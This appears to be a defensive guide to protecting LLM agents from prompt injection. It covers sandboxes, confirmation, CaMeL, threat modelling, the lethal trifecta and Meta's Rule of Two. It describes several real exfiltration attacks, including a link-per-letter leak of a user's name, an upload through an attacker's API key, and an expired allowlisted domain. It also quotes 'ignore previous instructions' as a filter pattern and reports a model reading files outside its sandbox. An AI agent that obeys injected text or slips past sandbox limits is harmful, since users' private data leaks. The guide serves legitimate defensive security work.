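Outbound limits help against every construction, including forged data, as long as the attacker's address isn't on the allowlist. They don't stop an attacker from corrupting a summary or deleting a file, and an injection can still spread to a colleague whose address is allowed. The main drawback is the delay for new contacts.

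### Sandboxes

A sandbox runs the agent's code in an environment with its own files and restricted network access. If the email assistant has a shell for converting attachments, the sandbox could contain only the attachment and a folder for the result. A malicious command could then damage the converted file but couldn't reach the rest of the user's files or upload the notes.

Sandboxing would have limited the "YOLO mode" attack on GitHub Copilot, as long as the editor's settings were outside the sandbox. But an agent is useful only if its output leaves the sandbox, and that output can carry an injection, as in the worm simulation at Anthropic and EPFL.

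Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in isolated cases, and then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. No attacker was involved, but an injected instruction could lead an agent to try the same exploit.

Sandboxes defend against code execution, changed settings and some forms of persistence, however the attacker worded the injection. They interfere most with coding work, where an agent often needs to download packages, use stored passwords or run programs that the sandbox lacks.

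### Asking the user

Confirmation requires a person to approve a proposed tool call before it runs. It suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as sending a file to a new address. It doesn't stop direct injection if the person who approves the action is the attacker, so a refund agent would need approval from an employee.

The agents that Choi and colleagues tested showed that a confirmation prompt can repeat the attacker's lie. Too many prompts are also a problem, because people who approve dozens of harmless actions stop reading. *SIEVE* tries to ask less often. It builds a plan from the user's request, and if an action and all its inputs match the plan, ordinary software lets it run. Otherwise the system calculates

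score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk).

Each part of the score is between 0 and 1. Necessity is a language model's judgement of whether the task needs the action, source is the reliability of the data behind the action, and risk is a fixed value for each tool. The system approves the action if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

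With these weights, the language model's judgement decides most cases. Even the riskiest action loses only 0.1, so if the model scores necessity at 1 and the other two parts are also 1, the total is 0.9 and the action runs without asking the user. A designer who wants the user to approve every file sent to a new address would need a separate rule.

In published tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.34% of runs and the agent completed 88% of its ordinary tasks. On AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out the right action from what it reads, attacks succeeded in 5.94% of runs and the agent completed 97.5% of its ordinary tasks. A simulated user answered the confirmation requests in these tests, so the results don't show what a busy person would approve.

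### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL separates the planning model from text an attacker can write. Its information-flow labels record where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels.

Suppose the user tells the email assistant, "Send the meeting notes to the client who asked for them this morning." The attacker, posing as that client, has sent an email that gives [the outside address].

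1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program:

```
emails  = read_inbox(today)
address = extract(emails, "address of the client who asked for the notes")
notes   = open_file("meeting notes")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the first line and labels the emails as text from outside senders.
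3. For the second line, a separate reading model receives the emails and returns an address. This model has no tools. The attacker's email persuades it to return the outside address, which keeps the label of the email it came from.
4. The software opens the notes and labels them as readable only by the people who attended the meeting.
5. Before the last line runs, the software checks the policy, a written rule that the notes can go only to permitted readers. The outside address isn't among them, so the software blocks the message or asks the user.

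The attacker fooled a model at step 3, but that model could only fill in a value. If the user had asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the program would have had no line for sending mail, and nothing written in an email could have added one.

CaMeL therefore offers a guarantee that training can't. If the software and the policy are correct, an email can't add a step to the plan or get a forbidden value past the policy, however the attacker words it. *AutoPI* points out that rewriting an injection can't even test a design like this. The guarantee has limits, though:

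- **False content in an allowed action.** The attacker's email can say that a meeting has moved. If the user asked the assistant to send a colleague a summary, the right person receives the wrong time, and no rule has stopped it. *SIEVE* gives a costlier example, a document that contains a real bill and an added "service fee" payable to the attacker. Both payments use an allowed tool and take their details from the same document.
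- **Influence without copying.** A program might send the notes only if an email says that the client has signed a contract. The attacker can't change the address but can decide whether the message goes out. CaMeL's strict version also labels actions that depend on such a decision, while the normal version labels only the values.
- **Poisoned tools.** The planning model reads the tool descriptions. Ji and colleagues treat these descriptions and the agent's memory as trustworthy, in line with earlier work that includes CaMeL, so a malicious MCP server falls outside what the design protects against.
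- **Mistakes in the software.** Choi and colleagues found a fault that made values lose their labels. Ji and colleagues found a previously unknown hole in the isolation of another framework.

Damianakis and Psounis add that such guarantees cover only control flow and data flow. The reading model is still just as easy to confuse.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, the agent completed 37% of its ordinary tasks with the strict version of CaMeL and 87% without CaMeL. Part of this drop comes from the design. The planner hasn't read the emails, so it can't plan for a request such as "Do what Alice's email asks", where the steps are in the email.

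### Robust models or contained agents

Relying on the model can avoid that drawback. A well-trained model can read Alice's email, do the reasonable things she asks and ignore the rest, without a list of rules. Training is also the only layer here that can keep a false statement out of a summary, because permissions control the agent's actions, not the accuracy of what it writes. Training has also improved a great deal. Claude Haiku 5.5 held up much better against the four attackers in *AutoPI* than spotlighting or Meta SecAlign did against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, although the attackers and budgets differed.

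The case for containment is that repeated attempts make even a low success rate dangerous. Anthropic warns that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% per attempt, about one would succeed on average. Repeated attempts don't weaken a rule that the meeting notes can go only to people who attended. It also doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the attacker's wording, and a company can read and check the rule.

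I think containment has the stronger case where one successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as leaking the notes, and training has it for actions the agent must be free to take. Neither replaces the other, because a contained agent can still mislead its user and a robust model still fails sometimes.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above. "Strong" means the layer stops nearly all attacks of that class within its scope, and "some" means it stops a useful share. The entries for outbound limits and sandboxes name the only harm those layers address. The ratings for the four constructions assume indirect delivery.

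| Layer | Direct | Indirect | Tag spoofing | Boundary spoofing | Encoding evasion | Social engineering | Execution escalation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | None | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little | Occasional damage to text |
| Training | Strong | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some | May ignore instructions the user wants followed |
| Narrow permissions | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Strong | Blocks unforeseen requests |
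| Outbound limits | Little | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Delays for new contacts |
| Sandbox | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | Missing files, programs and network access |
| Confirmation | None | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some | Interruptions |
| CaMeL | None | Strong | Strong | Some, or strong if strict | Strong | Some | Strong | Many unfinished tasks |

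## Choosing layers for a given deployment

Few companies can afford all these layers, and some layers won't help a particular agent. For example, a sandbox doesn't help an email assistant that can't run code. To decide which layers to pay for, a team needs a threat model, which is a written account of what an attacker might want from the agent, how they could get text to it and what the agent could then do for them.

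### The procedure in six steps

The examples here use the email assistant with its three tools.

1. **List what needs protecting.** *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) names two kinds of asset: the integrity of actions that matter, such as payments and sent messages, and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach. For the email assistant, these are the mail sent in the user's name and the contents of the mailbox and files. The accuracy of its summaries belongs on the list too, because people act on them.

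2. **List who can write to each input.** Anyone who knows the address can write to the inbox. Colleagues can edit shared files, and the user may have saved a stranger's attachment among them. The user's own message is usually trustworthy, but it may contain text the user pasted from elsewhere, and on a public service the user may be the attacker.

3. **List what each tool can do.** *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) separates tools that read, which let injections in, from tools with side effects, such as sending mail or deleting files, which attackers want to use. Some tools do both. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes how Ayush Paul got private data out of Claude through a tool that only fetched web pages. The tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the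 user's name by following them. The attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

4. **Find the paths from an untrusted input to a harmful action.** OpenAI calls this source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. The team should assume that the model obeys every injected instruction, which is the strongest attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. The list of paths then doesn't depend on a guess about how well the model resists.

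5. **Cut or narrow those paths.** Removing the mail tool cuts a path, and restricting its recipients narrows one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP also advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model, and to limit what it can do and where its output can go.

6. **Spend on detection for what remains.** A path that no longer exists doesn't need a detector, and a detector that covers fewer actions raises fewer false alarms.

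For the email assistant, steps 4 to 6 might produce this:

| Source | Harmful action | How to cut or narrow the path | What remains to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email | The assistant sends the meeting notes outside | Send them only to attendees and addresses the user has typed | Unusual requests from approved people |
| A shared file that someone has edited | The assistant sends a misleading message in the user's name | Save the message as a draft for the user to send | Drafts that don't fit the user's request |
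| An outsider's email | The assistant gives the user a false summary | None, unless the assistant stops reading outside mail | Claims in the summary that matter, checked against another source |

The last row has no good cut because reading outside mail is the assistant's job. A team can accept that if the summary only saves the user some reading, but not if someone uses it to decide which supplier to pay.

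### Willison's lethal trifecta

A full list of paths takes time, so many developers start with a shorter test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data.

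The email assistant has all three, but a single tool can have them too. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues written by an attacker, access private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. He doesn't consider filters advertised as stopping "95% of attacks" good enough, because an attacker can keep looking for the other 5%. Vendors have fixed most of the leaks he lists by blocking the route the data took. But a user who connects tools from several sources can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can then fix it.

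Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. The model can still read untrusted pages and files, so an injection can make an answer wrong.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions in general. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

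- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta based the rule on the trifecta and on a similar rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which lets them combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the Chromium rule to 2019.

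Meta applies its rule to an imaginary Email-Bot. To remove A (untrusted input), the bot could read mail only from trusted senders. To remove B (access to sensitive data), it could run in a test environment that has none. To limit C (changing state or communicating externally), it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting what the bot sends is the only practical option for an assistant that has to read strangers' mail and the user's own files.

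An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to internal systems, then permanently turns off communication before accessing them. What it read on the web may still mislead it, but it can no longer send anything out.

### An agent that destroys data without leaking any

Suppose an agent files documents that customers upload and deletes duplicates from the company's archive, but can't send anything to anyone. An attacker uploads a document containing a request to delete the archive.

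The agent does not meet the trifecta's conditions, because it cannot communicate externally. That is the right result for theft, but the company could still lose its archive. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta misses this kind of harm and welcomes Meta's Rule of Two because it also covers changes of state. Under that rule, the agent needs supervision because it reads untrusted documents (A), has access to private records (B) and can delete them (C).

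The case is harder if the archive holds only published documents. A designer who reads B as "private data" would conclude that the agent has only A and C, and let it run unsupervised. Meta's original diagram labelled that pair "safe". Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even where nothing is private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

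Under Ayzenberg's reading, the rule also flags the second agent if the company regards its published archive as sensitive. The company has to make that judgement when it lists what needs protecting in step 1, so the Rule of Two works better as a check on a threat model than as a replacement for one.

The rule applies to each session separately, so an agent with a memory could pass the test every time and still act on an attacker's text. It could save the text in a session without C and act on it in a later session without A. A team should therefore treat saved memory as an untrusted input unless it knows where every entry came from. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

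### What a better filter and a recipient rule are worth

Once a team has its list of paths, it can estimate what each layer would save. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 hostile messages reach the email assistant in a year. A filter misses 30% of them, and the model obeys 5% of those the filter misses:

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 15 hijacks.

Halving the filter's miss rate from 30% to 15% cuts the number of hijacks from 15 to 7.5. Blocking mail to unapproved recipients leaves the number at 15, because the model is just as easy to fool, but it prevents hijacks that depend on sending mail outside from achieving their goal.

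To compare the two, the team needs to know what the hijacks do. Suppose 12 of the 15 try to send the notes outside, at a loss of 100 units each, and the other three spoil a summary, at a loss of 10 units each.

| Change | Hijacks | Successful leaks | Spoiled summaries | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1,230 |
| Halve the filter's misses | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 615 |
| Block unapproved recipients | 15 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
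| Both | 7.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 15 |

The recipient rule saves 1,200 units a year and the better filter saves 615, but a company that counted only hijacks would have chosen the filter. Once the recipient rule is in place, the better filter saves just 15 more units a year, which may be less than the filter costs.

More generally, halving the misses halves the loss from every kind of attack, while the recipient rule removes only the loss that depends on outside mail. The rule is better if that loss is more than half of the total. For the agent that deletes archives, none of the loss depends on outside mail, so the rule would not help.

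The 5% has to be measured on messages that the filter missed. In LLMail-Inject, submissions that escaped detection triggered the mail tool much less often than those a defence caught, so a rate measured on all attacks would have been too high. The estimate also assumes that attackers don't adapt. If an attacker finds a wording that works and sends it a thousand times, the averages no longer apply.

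### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose the company buys a second filter that also misses 30% of attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual argument for layers: if each misses an attack with probability mᵢ and they fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Two such filters would miss 9% if their misses were independent, which would leave 90 messages and 4.5 hijacks. But if both look for commands such as "ignore previous instructions", an email that reads like a note from a colleague gets past both. If every email that gets past one filter also gets past the other, 300 messages still get through and the company still has 15 hijacks.

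Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that two layers both miss:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. At ρ = 0, the joint miss rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates. If two filters each miss 30% of attacks and ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 19.5%, which gives 9.75 hijacks, about twice as many as multiplying the miss rates would give.

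Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much real checks overlap. Yang tested a set of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose, such as publishing a password, to see which actions each would block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
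| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges both missed the same action nearly five times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. Choosing judges from different companies didn't clearly help. The rules and the judge both missed the same action about as often as predicted, probably because a pattern matcher and a language model tend to miss different cases.

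Yang also found that a check's score alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats referring an action to a person as a miss, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

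These results support combining different kinds of check, but not relying on pattern matching. The pattern-matching rules missed 53% of the actions in a set they weren't written for. The results also don't cover attacks adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them. A list of approved recipients doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks every address it doesn't contain.

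The safest way to learn how a set of layers performs is to attack them all together. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with seven jailbreak defences around an older open model. Estimates based on the separate layers were too low wherever the data allowed a clear comparison. By those estimates, the combined defences would wrongly refuse 60% of the harmless requests in the test, but they refused 83%. These were jailbreak defences on a small model, so the figures won't carry over to an email assistant, but every added filter brings its own false alarms there too.

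### Three deployments compared

The procedure leads to different defences for the email assistant, a coding agent with a shell, and a public customer-service bot that can give refunds. These choices are judgements and assume that each agent starts with an ordinary commercial model and no added defences.

| | Customer-service bot | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading classes | Direct injection, social engineering | Boundary spoofing, social engineering, indirect injection | Execution escalation, indirect injection, boundary spoofing |
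| First layer | Limits built into the refund tool | Limits on who can receive files | Sandbox with a restricted network |
| Second layer | An employee's approval for large refunds | Access to only the folders it needs | Passwords and keys for test systems only |
| Third layer | A model that resists direct injection | The user's confirmation for new addresses | An automatic check on each action |
| Leave out | Marking, CaMeL | Alerts on every email, a sandbox | Approval of every command |
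| Remaining risk | Many small refunds, embarrassing replies | False summaries, misuse by approved people | Malicious packages, bad code that someone merges |

#### The customer-service bot

The company has to protect its money and its customers' records from users, and anyone can open an account and message the agent. Direct injection therefore ranks first here, though it ranked last for the email assistant. It often includes a false claim, such as that an earlier refund never arrived.

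This bot can leak data through its replies, even if it has no mail tool or web access, because the customer who receives them may be the attacker. This channel is easy to overlook when checking for the trifecta, but if the bot can also open other people's orders, all three parts are present. The software should give it only the logged-in customer's records.

The refund tool should check the order in the company's own database, pay only to the original payment method, and cap the total refunded per order and per customer. Refunds above either cap go to an employee. The choice of model comes third. Zhang found that the success of direct injection depended strongly on the model and the type of business, so the company should test candidate models on its own refund policy.

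Marking and CaMeL can wait because they do nothing against direct injection. They become useful if the bot starts to read text from third parties, such as messages from sellers.

The main remaining risk is repeated claims. With a $20 cap, an attacker with 500 accounts could still take $10,000, so the company should also watch for similar claims across accounts. A refund cap also doesn't restrict what the bot says. The delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear at them.

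#### The email assistant

Boundary spoofing and social engineering rank highest for this deployment, as they did in the severity ranking. The company should first adopt the recipient rule from the worked example, which covers both. It should also restrict the assistant to the folders it needs, so that an attack that gets past the recipient rule exposes less data.

The recipient rule also needs to cover the user's own address. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain images from outside sites. When the user opened an email, the request for the image could send the attacker a link for downloading the user's files. The email assistant's application should therefore block outside images in anything the assistant writes.

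The third layer is confirmation, required only when the assistant is about to send a file to a new address. The details shown should come from the software's records. If the company has money left for detection, it should run a detector on those proposed messages, not on the whole inbox. The strict version of CaMeL would give more protection, but a general assistant using it would fail at too many ordinary tasks.

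A simpler design uses two sessions, one that summarises outside mail and has no tool for sending, and another that can send files but reads only the user's request. This doesn't suit a user who wants the assistant to answer mail unaided, and it fails if the user pastes the attacker's text into the second session.

The main remaining risk is that an attacker gets the assistant to report false information, such as a wrong meeting time. Someone who has taken over an attendee's mailbox can also still ask for the notes.

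#### The coding agent with a shell

A coding agent puts the most at risk. Teaching slides from UT Austin list the assets as uncommitted work, source code and its history, secrets, external accounts, build products, time and budget. The agent reads web pages, proposed code changes and the packages a project depends on, and the developer wants it to follow some of the instructions they contain. Execution escalation ranks first among the attacks because a shell turns almost any successful injection into code execution.

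The first layer should be a sandbox that holds a copy of the project and keeps the agent's own settings outside, so that an attack like the one on GitHub Copilot can't switch off the checks. The sandbox's network rules need as much care as its files. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but one of these was Anthropic's service for developers. An attacker could give the agent a key to the attacker's account on that service and have it upload the user's files there. Google's Antigravity had a similar problem, because its default list of approved sites included one where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. For each approved site, the team should check whether an attacker could have an account there too.

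The agent should also have passwords and keys only for test systems, with strict spending limits, as Willison recommends. If an attacker steals the passwords or keys, the company loses some test data and a limited amount of money.

The third layer replaces a person's approval of each command with an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work because the code wasn't their own, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide.

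Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts, fewer than one in 720, succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to production systems themselves, so the deploying company should keep human approval for those changes.

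Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but doubts that it solves the problem. He imagines a package whose instructions tell developers to download model files before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the program that downloads the files is malicious and steals all the data it can reach. Checking the command's wording would not reveal this. The sandbox and the limited keys would still reduce the damage, which is why they come before the classifier.

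The agent's code also has to leave the sandbox eventually. If an injection leads the agent to add a hidden weakness to the product, and a reviewer merges the change, none of the three layers will have stopped the attack.

### Changes that require a fresh analysis

A threat model describes the agent at the time of writing, so the team should go back to step 1 after any change that could add a source, a harmful action or a path between them.

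- **A new tool, or a new option in an old one.** When Notion added agents to its workspace software in September 2025, Abi Raghuram found that their search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. A PDF with hidden text could make an agent put a client list into an address and so send it to an attacker.
- **A new data source.** If the email assistant starts to read calendar invitations, strangers have another way in.
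- **A memory.** This creates paths between sessions that were safe separately.
- **New users.** When a team shares the email assistant, a colleague may want to use it to open files they aren't allowed to see.
- **Fewer confirmations, or a longer list of approved destinations.** Either can reopen a path that the team had narrowed.

Changing the model or rewording the system prompt normally adds no paths, because the analysis already assumed that the model would obey the attacker. Either change can affect how often attacks succeed, so the team should repeat its attack tests and update its calculations.

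A path can also reopen without any change to the agent. Salesforce's Agentforce could load images only from approved domains, but Salesforce had let one domain's registration expire. Researchers bought that domain in 2025 and received data about sales leads through it. A team should therefore recheck its approved destinations on a schedule, even if the agent hasn't changed.
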